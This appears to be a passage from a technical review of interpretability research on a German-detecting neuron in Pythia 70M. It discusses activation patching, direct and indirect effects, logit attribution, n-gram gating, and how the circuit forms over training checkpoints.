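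Single neurons can matter in large models too. In each of Ahmad's four models, all larger than Pythia 6.9B, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the true-or-false verdict. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, giving a single neuron the activation it has for the opposite verdict removed 53% of the gap between the logits for "true" and "false" answers. That experiment measured one decision at the token where the model gives its answer, whereas the loss on running text averages over every token, including the many that a given neuron hardly affects. A language neuron in a large model could likewise be decisive for a few words, even if ablating it changed the average loss by only 0.2%.

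## Path evidence: how the neuron gates German n-grams

Ablating neuron 669 raises the loss on German text. This increase combines the neuron's direct effect, which goes straight from the residual stream to the logits, and its indirect effect, which passes through layers 4 and 5.

### Separating the two routes

McGrath and colleagues point out that a component can influence the prediction at a later token only through an attention head. The neuron's direct effect on a prediction therefore comes only from its activation on the current token. When Pythia predicts the word after "Kommission", for example, the direct effect comes from the activation on the last token of "Kommission". The neuron's activations on earlier words affect this prediction only if attention in layer 4 or 5 carries them forward.

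The indirect route consists of eight paths. The attention and MLP parts of a layer run in parallel, so the German signal can pass through just one of the four parts of layers 4 and 5, or through one part of layer 4 and then one part of layer 5.

Quirke and colleagues separated the direct effect from these eight paths together by activation patching. This means running the model on a text while overwriting some of its activations with values saved from another run. They measured the direct effect as follows:

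1. Run the intact model on a German text and save the activations of all layers after the neuron.
2. Run the model on the same text with the neuron fixed at its English mean, and overwrite the later layers' activations with the saved ones.
3. Subtract the intact model's loss from the loss in step 2.

In step 2, the later layers contribute exactly what they would if the neuron were active, so any damage must come from the neuron's missing output in the residual stream.

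The procedure for the indirect effect swaps the roles:

1. Run the model on the German text with the neuron fixed at its English mean, and save the activations of all later layers.
2. Run the model on the same text with the neuron left alone, and overwrite the later layers' activations with the saved ones.
3. Subtract the intact model's loss from the loss in step 2.

This time the neuron's output is in the stream as usual, but layers 4 and 5 contribute what they would without it.

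In the trained model, both procedures greatly increased loss on German text. Layers 4 and 5 may have partly compensated for the neuron's absence, which would hide some of its importance, but the indirect result shows that the changes in these layers made the German predictions worse on average.

### Why the two effects need not add up

Quirke and colleagues call the indirect effect the complement of the direct effect. The two are complementary in the paths they cover, since every path from the neuron to the output either avoids the later layers or passes through them. But the increases in loss from the direct and indirect procedures can sum to more or less than the increase from a plain ablation.

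The final residual stream is a sum, so removing the neuron's own output and changing the later layers' output would shift each logit by amounts that add exactly if the divisor in the final normalisation stayed the same. In practice, each intervention changes the divisor a little, so the logit shifts add only approximately. Converting logits to loss causes a much larger departure from additivity.

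To see how, write the probability of the correct token as 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the natural log of its odds. The loss is then ln(1 + exp(−d)). Suppose that d is −2 without any help from the neuron, that the neuron's own output adds 1, and that its influence through later layers adds 3. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general:

| What the run lacks | d | Probability of correct token | Loss (nats) | Rise in loss |
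|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (intact model) | 2 | 88% | 0.13 | |
| the neuron's own output (direct effect) | 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| its influence through later layers (indirect effect) | −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 1.19 |
| both (total effect) | −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 2.00 |

The two separate rises in loss sum to 1.37, less than the 2.00 rise from the ablation. Each route partly compensates when the other is removed, because the probability of a token that is already very likely falls little when it loses one source of support. If the two routes pushed the correct token in opposite directions, the sum would exceed the rise from the ablation.

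The size of each effect also depends on the starting point. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, proved that the total effect of a change equals its direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. In the example, the reverse change starts from the ablated model and restores only the later layers' contribution, which raises d from −2 to 1 and lowers the loss by 1.81. Subtracting −1.81 from the direct effect of 0.19 gives the total of 2.00. The later layers' effect is 1.19 nats measured from the intact model and 1.81 measured from the ablated one, and both figures are equally valid. In a linear system the two would be equal, and the direct and indirect effects would sum to the total.

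Pearl gives an extreme example in which a patient takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. Giving the drug without aspirin, which the patient doesn't take when untreated, improves nothing, so the direct effect is zero. If aspirin does nothing alone, the indirect effect is also zero, yet the treatment cures the patient. Starting from the treated patient, removing either the drug or the aspirin undoes the whole cure, so each effect equals the total effect and their sum is twice the total. Quirke's procedures start from the intact model, which corresponds to the treated patient.

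The separate parts of an effect sometimes add up to roughly the total anyway. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) measured gender bias in GPT-2 models by changing a word in the prompt. One model gave "he" 0.14 times the probability of "she" after "The nurse said that", and 13.1 times after "The man said that". They split this change into the part that passed through chosen neurons or attention heads and the part that did not. The two parts roughly summed to the total, which they found surprising in a non-linear model. Their measure was a ratio of two tokens' probabilities, in which the other tokens cancel out, so the result is little evidence about whether the parts would also sum for a loss.

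The two procedures therefore show that both routes matter for neuron 669, but they do not support a claim such as "60% of the effect is indirect".

### The direct route: a boost to common German tokens

The patching procedure gives the size of the direct effect without showing which words the neuron favours. Direct logit attribution fills that gap. For each entry in the vocabulary, it takes the dot product of the neuron's output weights with that token's vector in the unembedding:

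attribution(token) = output weights · unembedding vector of the token

The result is one number per token, the amount the token's logit rises for each unit of the neuron's activation, ignoring the final rescaling. For example, with three dimensions instead of 512, suppose the output weights were (0.5, −1, 2), the vector for "und" were (1, 0, 1) and the vector for "and" were (2, 1, 0). The attribution would be 0.5 + 0 + 2 = 2.5 for "und" and 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 for "and". An activation of 0.4 would then add 1 to the logit of "und" and not change the logit of "and".

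The calculation needs only the model's weights and no text, but it is closely related to patching. McGrath and colleagues showed that when the final divisor is held fixed, the direct effect of an ablation on a logit is the change in the component's output multiplied by the unembedding. For a single neuron, that is the change in activation times the attribution, divided by the final divisor.

Quirke and colleagues applied the method to common words. They took the 200 most frequent tokens in each of the German and English parliamentary texts, leaving out tokens with no letters, such as punctuation and numbers. They then removed tokens that were frequent in both languages, which left 188 per language, and averaged the neuron's attribution over each list. On average, the neuron strongly boosted the German tokens, while its attribution to the English tokens was close to zero.

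The difference between the lists' averages matters more than either average alone, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. This difference shows that the neuron shifts probability from common English words to common German ones.

This shift improves predictions in German text and worsens them elsewhere. Suppose the boosted tokens together had half the probability and the neuron added 1 to each of their logits. Their combined probability would rise to 73%, which would lower the loss by 0.38 nats if the next token were one of them and raise it by 0.62 nats otherwise. The boost lowers the average loss only if the neuron is active where these tokens are likely, and the probing results show that it mostly is.

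The boost follows what Quirke and colleagues call German unigram statistics, which record how common each token is in German, whatever comes before it. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues found neurons with a similar role in the larger Pythia 410M. These raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in the training text, which moves the prediction towards or away from the overall token frequencies. The model's predictions were closer to those frequencies when it was less certain. By analogy, neuron 669's direct boost probably helps most where the preceding words give little information about the next one.

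An average over 188 tokens can hide large differences between them. The neuron might boost a few words like "und" and "der" strongly and most others hardly at all. It might also boost common Dutch words, which were on neither list. Ranking the whole vocabulary by attribution would settle both points. Gurnee and colleagues did this for neurons that are active on punctuation at the end of a sentence, and found that these neurons boost most capitalised tokens and suppress most lowercase ones. The lowercase tokens with the largest increases included "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests that the same neurons also help to complete web addresses after a full stop.

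Direct logit attribution also misses effects that pass through the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Stolfo and colleagues studied neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small that write almost entirely in directions the unembedding nearly ignores. Attribution shows almost no effect for these neurons, but they make the stream larger, which increases the divisor, shrinks all the logits and makes the model less confident. To detect this effect, the researchers ablated each neuron twice, once normally and once with the divisor frozen. The two results differed substantially for six such neurons, but not significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. Neuron 669 is probably more like the randomly chosen neurons, since its attribution varies considerably across tokens, but a near-zero average for English tokens does not prove that it has no effect on English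 logits.

The direct route is also inherently limited, because the neuron's own output favours the same German words after every token. Completing a German word usually requires a particular ending after a particular pair of tokens, which that output alone cannot supply.

### Choosing the trigrams

To find predictions that depend on the neuron through later layers, Quirke and colleagues searched German text for tokens where ablating it raised the loss a lot by the indirect route. This alone turned up many uninteresting cases, so they kept only trigrams that met three further conditions:

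- The total rise in loss under ablation was high.
- The loss was low when the neuron was intact.
- The rise from the indirect effect was larger than the rise from the direct effect.

The condition on the intact loss ensures that the intact model can predict the completion. Loss can also rise sharply on a token the model already predicts badly, but that rise would be little evidence of how the model completes German words. Comparing the two effects removes tokens that depend on the neuron mainly because they are common German words.

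A prediction that passes these tests in a parliamentary speech may still depend on more than the two tokens before it. Suppose the tokenizer split *Vorsitzender* ("chairman") into "Vors", "itz" and "ender". The model might predict "ender" because of "Vors" and "itz", or because the full word had appeared earlier in the speech. To test each trigram in isolation, the researchers placed it after 20 random tokens drawn from the 100 most frequent German ones and had the model predict the trigram's last token.

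These prompts have no grammar or topic, and there are too many possible prompts for the model to have memorised them. The only useful clues left are the last two tokens and the fact that the text is German. The researchers used the test to check the trigrams and discarded those that failed. Testing on new text also guards against flukes, because items chosen for extreme results in one sample tend to have less extreme results in the next.

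Ablating the neuron more than doubled the loss on the final set of 189 trigrams. Because the loss is −ln p, doubling it squares the probability p of the correct token. The damage depends on how low the loss was to begin with. A completion at 80% would fall to 64% and remain likely, while one at 50% would fall to 25%. Of the two routes, the indirect effect accounted for the rise in median loss.

That last result follows partly from the selection, because they kept only trigrams whose indirect effect exceeded the direct one. The more informative findings are that they found as many as 189 such trigrams and that the dependence persisted in jumbled text, since the selection guaranteed neither.

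Quirke and colleagues concede that the procedure "cherry-picks n-grams where the German neuron matters" and make no claim about German n-grams in general. They do not say how many trigrams they started with, so the 189 could be a large or a small share of those the model has learned. The procedure could yield this set even if the model completed most German sequences without the neuron. The set is also narrower because its trigrams come from the European Parliament and probably include many fragments of stock phrases from debates.

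### The gate

If ablating a neuron in layer 3 damages the completion of specific sequences in later layers, something in those layers must combine the two kinds of information. The simplest candidate is a single unit that receives two inputs. One, m, is 1 when the last two tokens match the start of a trigram and 0 when they do not. The other, g, is 1 when neuron 669 signals German and 0 when it is off or ablated. The unit computes

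output = max(0, m + g − 1.5)

When both inputs are 1, the output is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. When only one or neither is 1, the sum is negative and the output is 0. So the unit responds to the sequence only in German text, and ablating the neuron silences the unit even when the sequence is present. If an output of 0.5 added 3 to the completion's logit, silencing the unit would divide the completion's odds by about 20, and a probability of 80% would fall to 17%.

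This is the same idea as the AND unit max(0, x + y − 1) that Gurnee and colleagues describe, with a stricter threshold. Their unit outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, and is exactly at its threshold when one input is 1 and the other is 0. If a stray English token gave g a value of 0.4 while m was 1, their unit would output 0.4, while the stricter one would still output 0. The stricter unit responds more weakly when both inputs are present, but larger output weights can make up for this.

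A real unit would also have to detect the match. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that an early neuron can detect "social security" by combining the embedding of the current token, "security", with the output of an attention head that copies information from the previous token, "social". A German version would need three inputs, for the current token, the previous token and whether the text is German. With a threshold of 2.5 instead of 1.5, it would output 0.5 when all three were 1 and 0 otherwise. Training could equally put the match in an early layer and the gate in a later one, as the two-input version assumes.

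Patching the toy unit both ways shows why a gate appears only in the indirect effect. The direct procedure takes the unit's activation from the intact run, so the activation stays at 0.5 and the unit still supports the completion. The indirect procedure keeps neuron 669 active but takes the unit's activation from the ablated run, where it was 0, so the unit no longer supports the completion. The 189 trigrams show the same pattern.

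But a gate is not the only arrangement that would produce this pattern. Suppose one group of later units detected the token pair in any language and another simply passed on the German signal by boosting certain German tokens. The two contributions would add up in the logit of the completion without either depending on the other. Ablating neuron 669 would remove the second contribution, and the loss would rise by the indirect route. The two arrangements differ when the token pair is absent. With invented contributions to the completion's logit, they look like this:

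| Last two tokens match | Neuron 669 | With a gate | With separate contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | active | 3 | 3 |
| yes | ablated | 0 | 2 |
| no | active | 0 | 1 |
| no | ablated | 0 | 0 |

With a gate, the neuron adds 3 to this logit after the right pair and nothing after any other. With separate contributions, it adds 1 in both cases. Subtracting the neuron's effect on the same completion after unrelated pairs from its effect after the right pair would therefore distinguish the two accounts, but the paper reports no such comparison. The selection rules make a purely additive account less likely, since a general boost would have to be large to double the loss on 189 different completions, and would then interfere with other German words. The rules don't exclude that account, though, and a real network may do some of both.

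The researchers could also test English prompts, drawing the 20 random tokens from the most frequent English ones and adding the same trigrams. The neuron should be off without any ablation, so a failure to complete the trigram could not come from an artificial activation value. The two German tokens at the end might switch the neuron on, but the researchers could check this by recording its activation there. If the gate account is right, setting the neuron to its average activation on German text should restore the completions in these prompts.

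The toy unit's gate is also sharper than the evidence supports. The loss figures show that completions get much worse without the German neuron, which is compatible with n-gram neurons that respond more weakly without switching off completely, although Quirke and colleagues write in their abstract that these neurons "only activate if the German neuron is active". GELU has no hard threshold, and other neurons may supply part of the German signal. If g were the sum of 0.7 from neuron 669 and 0.3 from elsewhere, ablating the neuron would reduce the output of a unit with a threshold of 1.2 from 0.8 to 0.1, so the unit would still weakly support the completion.

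### Which components carry the n-grams

Quirke and colleagues describe the carriers in two ways that seem to conflict. In the abstract, they refer to "late layer neurons" that recognise and continue German n-grams, and in the discussion they place them in later feed-forward (MLP) layers. But in the related-work section, they say that contextual n-grams "are not aligned with the neuron basis". A feature is aligned with the neuron basis when a single neuron represents it, as neuron 669 does for German.

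Both descriptions can be true if groups of neurons represent the n-grams jointly. Layers 4 and 5 have 4,096 neurons between them, which have to handle English, code and much else besides German. Each German n-gram could use several neurons, and each neuron could contribute to many n-grams, much as three polysemantic neurons in Pythia 1B together identify "social security". No single neuron would then represent *Vorsitzender*. The paper does not explicitly give this explanation or list the neurons involved.

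The published evidence shows that a German neuron in layer 3 improves the completion at the output, and that this effect runs through layers 4 and 5. The patching procedures overwrite those layers as a block, so they do not separate the eight paths or show how much attention contributes compared with the MLPs. The evidence therefore does not trace the complete circuit from a trigram's first two tokens, through the attention head that brings them together and the units that combine them with the German signal, to the logit of the third token.

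Pearl's framework extends to path-specific effects, which isolate the influence that travels along a chosen set of paths. For the German neuron, a researcher could give the ablated value only to the MLP in layer 5 and the normal value to every other component. If this alone removed most of the completions, the gate would be in that MLP. These effects are often impossible to measure in medicine or social science because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment, but a researcher can run a language model on the same text repeatedly and change one input at a time.

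The weights offer a clue that takes less compute to get. Direct logit attribution, with the unembedding vector replaced by the input weights of a neuron in layer 4 or 5, would show how strongly neuron 669 pushes that neuron up or down. A neuron that works like the toy gate should have a clearly positive value. This would identify candidates among the 4,096 neurons, and ablating them in groups would show which ones the trigram predictions depend on.

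Even with such a list, it would be hard to tell what each late neuron does. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the problem with "Eiffel Tower", which takes four tokens: "E", "iff", "el" and " Tower". A late neuron that makes " Tower" more likely after "el" may detect the sequence itself, or earlier layers may detect that the text is about the Eiffel Tower and the late neuron may only convert that information into the next token. For a German trigram, the n-gram detector would be in layer 4 or 5 in the first case. In the second, it would be earlier, and the late layers would contribute the gate and the output.

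The lack of single-neuron carriers is a smaller obstacle to tracing than it seemed in 2023, when researchers were increasingly turning to sparse autoencoders. These are separately trained networks that represent a layer's activations with a larger set of units, few of which are active at once. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that ordinary MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as sparse autoencoder units, and built a pipeline that traces circuits directly through the neurons. A circuit can thus involve several neurons per feature and still be small enough to map. Applying such a method to the 189 trigrams would show whether a few dozen late neurons account for most of them or the computation is spread across both layers.

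A full map might also reveal roles for the neuron that the trigram search could not find. In the NeurIPS abstract, Quirke and colleagues say that "one role" of the neuron is to unlock contextual n-grams, and in the full paper they say they are unsure whether it contributes to other circuits. Their search required a completion that the model predicts well from two tokens, so it would miss effects on German word order, agreement between an article and a distant noun, or any prediction that needs a longer stretch of text. They suggest either identifying every circuit that the neuron takes part in or showing that the boost to common words and the n-gram completions together account for its whole effect on the loss.

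## Checkpoint evidence: when each part formed

In the trained model, ablating neuron 669 impairs the completion of certain German trigrams through its effect on layers 4 and 5. To find out whether the model had relied on the neuron for these completions from the start, Quirke and colleagues repeated their measurements on copies of Pythia 70M saved throughout training. The model learned to complete the trigrams early, at about the time the neuron began to separate German from English, but it came to depend on the neuron for them only much later.

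### From checkpoint numbers to training steps

A training step is one update of the model's weights. Each step of a Pythia run uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, about 2.1 million tokens, and a full run takes 143,000 steps. Biderman and colleagues saved 154 copies of the model, called checkpoints: the untrained model at step 0, ten copies at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one copy every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000.

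Quirke and colleagues date their results by checkpoint number and do not give steps. If they number the 154 checkpoints from zero, checkpoint 10 is step 512, and from checkpoint 11 onwards

step = 1,000 × (checkpoint − 10)

The main dates in their paper then convert as follows:

| Checkpoint | Step | Tokens seen | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 512 | 1.1 billion | 0.4% |
| 13 | 3,000 | 6.3 billion | 2% |
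| 15 | 5,000 | 10 billion | 3% |
| 20 | 10,000 | 21 billion | 7% |
| 30 | 20,000 | 42 billion | 14% |
| 100 | 90,000 | 189 billion | 63% |
| 153 | 143,000 | 300 billion | 100% |

This numbering is an inference, but it fits Quirke and colleagues' observation that the early improvement, at about checkpoint 10, coincides with the learning-rate warm-up. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights, and during warm-up it rises linearly from near zero to its maximum. According to *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026), Pythia's warm-up ends at step 1,430, so step 512 falls inside it, when the learning rate is at about 36% of its maximum. If "checkpoint 10" meant the tenth of the evenly spaced copies, the improvement would come at step 10,000, long after the warm-up.

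This reading also fits the software. Quirke and colleagues thank the developers of TransformerLens, a library for loading and studying language models. Users of the library can request a checkpoint by either its index or its step number, according to the documentation of the *transformer_lens.loading_from_pretrained module*. Counting from one instead of zero would move the early improvement to step 256 and the later dates by only 1,000 steps, without changing the order of events.

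Given the warm-up remark, Quirke's neuron 669 almost certainly belongs to the retrained model, while Gurnee's neurons come from the first release, V0. V0 had no checkpoints before step 1,000, because Biderman's team added the early ones when they retrained the models. In V0 the warm-up would be over by the second checkpoint, so an improvement at checkpoint 10 could not coincide with it.

Plots with checkpoint number on the horizontal axis stretch out the start of training. The first ten intervals between checkpoints take up about 7% of the axis but cover 0.4% of the training steps. A brief slope at the left edge of such a plot is therefore steeper when drawn against steps.

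### The early improvement

Around checkpoint 10, the model's loss fell quickly on English text, German text and the 189 selected German trigrams, almost all of which improved together. Many neurons also began to separate German from English. Quirke and colleagues call this a phase transition, meaning a sudden improvement over a short stretch of training. Afterward, the trigram loss fell only slightly over the remaining 99% of the run.

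The model had seen little German by then. At the rate estimated earlier for the whole run, roughly 120 million German parliamentary tokens in 300 billion, it would have seen about 430,000 of these tokens by step 512 and 2.5 million by step 3,000, plus whatever German the web pages and subtitles contained. Researchers could count the tokens directly with the tools EleutherAI published for reconstructing every training batch.

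Neuron 669 reached an F1 of 0.9 by checkpoint 13 (step 3,000) and 0.97 by checkpoint 30 (step 20,000). If the errors were split evenly between missed German and false alarms, these scores would correspond to about 400 and 120 mistakes on the 4,000 test items. So most of the improvement came early, but errors still fell by about 70% over the next 17,000 steps. Most of the other German detectors peaked at about checkpoint 10 and then got worse.

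The F1 score does not show which errors disappeared. To see whether the late gain came from better use of context, one could score the neuron at checkpoints 13 and 30 separately on strings that both languages share, such as "die".

These dates are coarse. The checkpoints on either side of step 512 are at steps 256 and 1,000, so two changes several hundred steps apart can look simultaneous. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) faced the same limit in *Copying Before Suppression*, which studies a different task in Pythia 160M. Each prompt introduces two people, names one of them again as the giver of an object, and stops. The model should continue with the other person's name. At step 2,000 it chose the right name over the repeated one on only 32% of prompts. At that step, one attention head that later helps suppress the repeated name gave that name less than 1% of its attention. At the next checkpoint,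 1,000 steps later, the head gave it 85%. We can't tell from the published checkpoints whether that change took fifty steps or a thousand.

Dahiya and Blondin also used a separately trained 160M model with checkpoints every 50 steps around the transition. Its accuracy was lowest at step 2,850 instead of 2,000. A new run with more checkpoints would show more precisely when the German neuron formed, but it might form at a different step than in the original run.

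A second problem is that the dates for the neuron and the trigrams come from different kinds of measurement. The F1 score uses the neuron's activation directly, while the trigram loss depends on the model's output, which passes through the unembedding. The unembedding is still changing early in training. He and colleagues found that in Pythia 160M, 1B and 6.9B it reorganises most between steps 512 and about 1,600, which is when loss on the German trigrams falls.

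During that period the model's internal state can contain more information than its output shows. He et al. took the final vectors that Pythia 1B produced at step 256 on Wikipedia text in nine languages and decoded them with the unembedding from step 1,000. The loss was 1.50 nats lower than with the step 256 unembedding. For vectors from step 512, the gain was 0.15 nats. In Pythia 6.9B, a probe on the final vectors could distinguish singular from plural subjects almost perfectly by step 512, while the model's choice between verb forms like "is" and "are" was still at chance.

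He's team did not study Pythia 70M, but if the same lag occurred there, parts of the trigram circuits existed before their effect was visible in the loss. The neuron and the trigram completions may therefore not have formed at quite the same time. The lag cannot explain the much later growth in reliance on the neuron, because once the unembedding has reorganised, each checkpoint's vectors are decoded best by its own unembedding table or a neighbouring checkpoint's.

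Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested Pythia models on artificial text that matched only certain statistics of the Pile. In one version the tokens had the right frequencies but a random order, and in another each token depended only on the one before it. The loss on both kinds of text reached a first low point between steps 64 and 256, and it did so earlier on the frequency-only text. A trigram completion depends on two earlier tokens, so learning it later, at around step 512, fits this order.

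Belrose's team, who also retrained the 70M model with a longer warm-up, found that the random seed had very little effect on these curves. Ten runs of Pythia 70M with different seeds are public. The German timeline comes from one run, and repeating the analysis on the others would show whether a lasting German neuron forms in every run and whether the model always comes to rely on it late.

### German detectors that did not last

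The 229 German detectors, 1.9% of the model's neurons, each reached an F1 of at least 0.85 at some checkpoint. If errors are split evenly between false positives and false negatives, an F1 of 0.85 corresponds to about 600 mistakes in 4,000, so these were good detectors but not close to neuron 669 at its best. Because the count covers all of training, the number of German detectors at any one checkpoint could be smaller, and the paper does not give it.

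The typical F1 of this group dropped steeply between checkpoints 10 and 15 (steps 512 to 5,000), so most of these neurons detected German for a few thousand steps, about 3% of training, and then stopped. Quirke and colleagues describe them as unlearned or repurposed. A falling F1 means only that the neuron's activation no longer separates the two languages, and the paper does not examine what the neurons did afterwards.

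Ablating most of these neurons had no noticeable effect, but the team plotted the ablations only at every tenth checkpoint. If the sampling began at checkpoint 0, it included checkpoints 10 (step 512) and 20 (step 10,000) but none between them. Most of the short-lived detectors had stopped detecting German by checkpoint 15, so the test would have measured them only once, while the whole model was changing fast. Ablating a detector that was most useful at step 2,000 would have almost no effect at either sampled step. Ablating all 229 neurons at each checkpoint from 10 to 15, individually and together, would be a fairer test of whether they mattered while they were active.

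The same rise and fall occurs in image classifiers. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, studied ResNet-50, a network of about fifty layers, as it learned to sort photographs into the classes of the ImageNet collection. Some of its neurons respond mainly to one class, such as a particular breed of dog. They measured this with a selectivity index:

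selectivity = (mean activation on the favourite class − mean on the others) / (sum of the two means)

A neuron whose average activation is 3 on the class it responds to most and 1 on the others scores (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. A neuron that responds to only one class scores 1, and one that responds equally to all classes scores 0.

Average selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch, which is one pass through the training images. Over the next few epochs it fell in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers. Quirke and colleagues point out that this resembles what happened to their German detectors, except that the German neurons track a property of the whole text instead of one of the network's output classes, and a few of them survived and became important.

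A third, more telling difference is in the effect of switching the neurons off. Switching off Ranadive's class-selective neurons in the early and middle layers did more damage in the first epochs, when they were common, than later, although even then it did less damage than switching off the same number of random neurons. Switching off the German detectors had hardly any effect at any tested checkpoint. The methods may explain part of this difference. Ranadive's team removed more and more neurons in order of selectivity, while Quirke's team removed the 229 detectors one at a time, which hides the importance of neurons that duplicate one another.

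Ranadive's team also penalized selectivity in the early and middle layers during training, a test that has no counterpart for the German neuron. The penalty lowered the network's accuracy throughout training when it applied from the first epoch, but had little effect when it began after that epoch. So the network needed selective neurons early on to train well, but could later do without them. A similar penalty on German detection in Pythia's first few thousand steps would show whether the short-lived neurons help the lasting one to form or are a by-product. The team warns that its result may not carry over to language. The time scales are also hard to compare, since Pythia's whole run is less than one pass through the Pile.

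### The slow growth of reliance

Neuron 669's activation distinguished German from English text well by step 3,000, but the neuron had little effect on the model's predictions at first. Ablating it raised the loss on German text by 0.4% at step 10,000 (checkpoint 20) and by over 10% by step 90,000 (checkpoint 100). If the loss before ablation is 3 nats, a 0.4% increase lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 1%, and a 10% increase lowers it by about a quarter.

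The trigrams show the same pattern more strongly. Before checkpoint 30, ablating the neuron barely changed the model's loss on them. From step 20,000 on, the effect grew gradually until ablation more than doubled the loss. Over the same period, the intact model's loss on these trigrams hardly improved.

Together these two facts imply that the ablated model got worse at the trigrams as training went on. Suppose the intact model's loss on a trigram was 0.4 nats from step 10,000 onwards, a probability of 67%. With the neuron ablated, the model would still give about 67% at step 10,000, but its loss would be at least 0.8 nats at the end of training, a probability of 45% or less. The extra training made the model rely on the German signal for a prediction it could already make without it, and did not make the prediction much better.

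Pinning the neuron to its English average can do little harm until its activation on German differs from that average, and it can do little harm to a completion the model has not yet learned. Reliance on the neuron therefore had to appear after both parts had formed, or at the same time as them. But this did not require the delay of about 17,000 steps between the neuron reaching an F1 of 0.9 and the trigrams first clearly relying on it. The model could have learned the trigrams with the gate already in place.

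The growth could have come from the neuron, from the layers after it, or from both. If the neuron's activation on German doubled, or its output weights did, its contribution to the input of later layers would double, and ablating it would do more damage even if those layers had not changed. The F1 score would not reflect this, because the probe can halve its own weight to compensate. Later layers could also have become more sensitive to the same signal. Quirke and colleagues do not separate these possibilities.

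Dahiya and Blondin used a method that could help separate changes in one component from changes in the rest of the model. They took the trained weights of the head that suppresses the repeated name and put them in the same head at the checkpoint where the model did worst, leaving everything else unchanged. In Pythia 160M, 410M and 1B, this closed between 35% and 68% of the gap between the early and final preference for the right name. A researcher could likewise give neuron 669 at step 10,000 its final input and output weights and ablate it again. If the damage rose from 0.4% to several percent, much of the growth in the neuron's effect would come from changes in the neuron itself. If it did not, the later layers probably had to adapt, but the neuron's final input weights might also not suit the earlier model, because the layers that feed it change during training too.

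Quirke and colleagues split the neuron's effect at every fifth checkpoint into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through later layers. Both parts became large on ordinary German text. On the trigrams, the growth came through the indirect part. The neuron's direct boost to common English words stayed close to zero throughout training.

In their abstract, Quirke and colleagues write that the two parts formed "with independent functions", the neuron's being to boost common German words. But at step 10,000 the neuron's total contribution to German text amounted to 0.4% of the loss. Either this function was very small at first, or other neurons could do the same job when this one was missing. The team say they do not understand why context neurons form so early when the model hardly uses them.

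Whether the growth counts as gradual depends partly on the scale. It is clearly gradual in steps, since the climb from 0.4% to over 10% took up to 80,000 steps and the early improvement took perhaps a thousand. But learning in neural networks often follows the logarithm of the number of steps more closely than the number itself. If the early improvement ran from step 128 to step 1,000, which the published dates allow, the training time doubled about three times during it, compared with just over three times during a climb from step 10,000 to step 90,000. On a logarithmic axis the two changes could look about equally wide, and the clearest difference would be that only the early improvement lowered the loss.

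### Whether selection explains the rise

Quirke's team chose the 189 trigrams because they depend strongly on the neuron, apparently in the fully trained model. Trigrams chosen this way will tend to show increasing reliance on the neuron over training, whether or not German trigrams in general did.

To see how strong this effect can be, suppose that the reliance of each German trigram on the neuron wandered at random during training, starting at zero, with no overall trend. Averaged over all trigrams, reliance would stay at zero. Now pick the trigrams with the highest reliance at the last step, T, and look back. For a random walk of this kind, their expected reliance at an earlier step t is

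reliance at step t = final reliance × t / T

Trigrams chosen for having the highest final reliance on the neuron would show a steady climb from zero to their final value even if nothing pushed trigrams towards the neuron. Trigrams chosen for the lowest final reliance would show an equally steady decline. The trigram curve alone therefore cannot show that training tends to tie German sequences to the neuron.

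The ordinary German text avoids this objection because Quirke and colleagues did not choose its 2,000 validation examples for their dependence on the neuron. If the model had come to rely on the neuron for some predictions and stopped relying on it for as many others, the average would have stayed flat. It rose about 25-fold, from 0.4% to over 10%, so reliance on the neuron grew overall. Falling loss on the text could explain little of this rise. Even if the original loss had halved between the two checkpoints, the increase in nats would still have grown more than twelvefold.

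Quirke's team focused on neuron 669, which has the largest ablation effect of the 229 German neurons. This introduces some selection bias, because a neuron picked for its final importance will tend to have been less important earlier. But neuron 669 also has the highest F1 score, so it would have been picked on that score alone, without any ablation. Its importance did rise during training, though the selection limits what this shows about other German neurons, most of which never became important.

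Selection does not explain the early part of the trigram curve either. The search kept trigrams that the intact model predicts well, regardless of when it learned them, so it could have found sequences that the model learned at step 50,000 and that depended on the neuron from the start. But the model learned almost all of the selected trigrams during the early improvement. The search probably favours common sequences, which a model learns first, so rarer German trigrams may have developed differently.

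A set chosen at the end of training also misses components that mattered only for a while. The attention heads Dahiya and Blondin chose at the checkpoint where the model did worst copied the repeated name into the prediction, which made the model's choice worse. The head they chose in the trained model suppresses that name, and it was almost inactive at the earlier checkpoint. Someone who traced only that head back through training would have seen its weak helpful effect grow stronger and missed the harmful heads.

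The equivalent test for German would repeat the trigram search at step 10,000 or 20,000 and track the trigrams it finds through later checkpoints. If few trigrams depended on the neuron at that step, the gate was absent then. If many did but their reliance later faded, the model would have replaced one set of dependent trigrams with another. The effect of 0.4% on German text at step 10,000 makes it more likely that the search would find few, but a small average can include a few large effects.

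### Two names and two accounts of the timing

Quirke and colleagues call the final arrangement a second-order circuit, but they define the term in two slightly different ways. In the results, they mean a circuit made of components that already existed. In the discussion, they add that such a circuit forms gradually after its parts are in place, rather than in a phase transition. A circuit assembled from existing parts in a few hundred steps would therefore meet only the first definition.

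In the abstract on the page of the NeurIPS workshop Attributing Model Behavior at Scale, Quirke and colleagues call the arrangement a "hierarchical feature" and write that the circuits "of the contextual neuron itself form gradually", along with the contextual n-grams. The full paper's abstract has a different name for the arrangement and a different timeline, in which the detection of German forms early in training and only the contextual n-gram circuit forms gradually.

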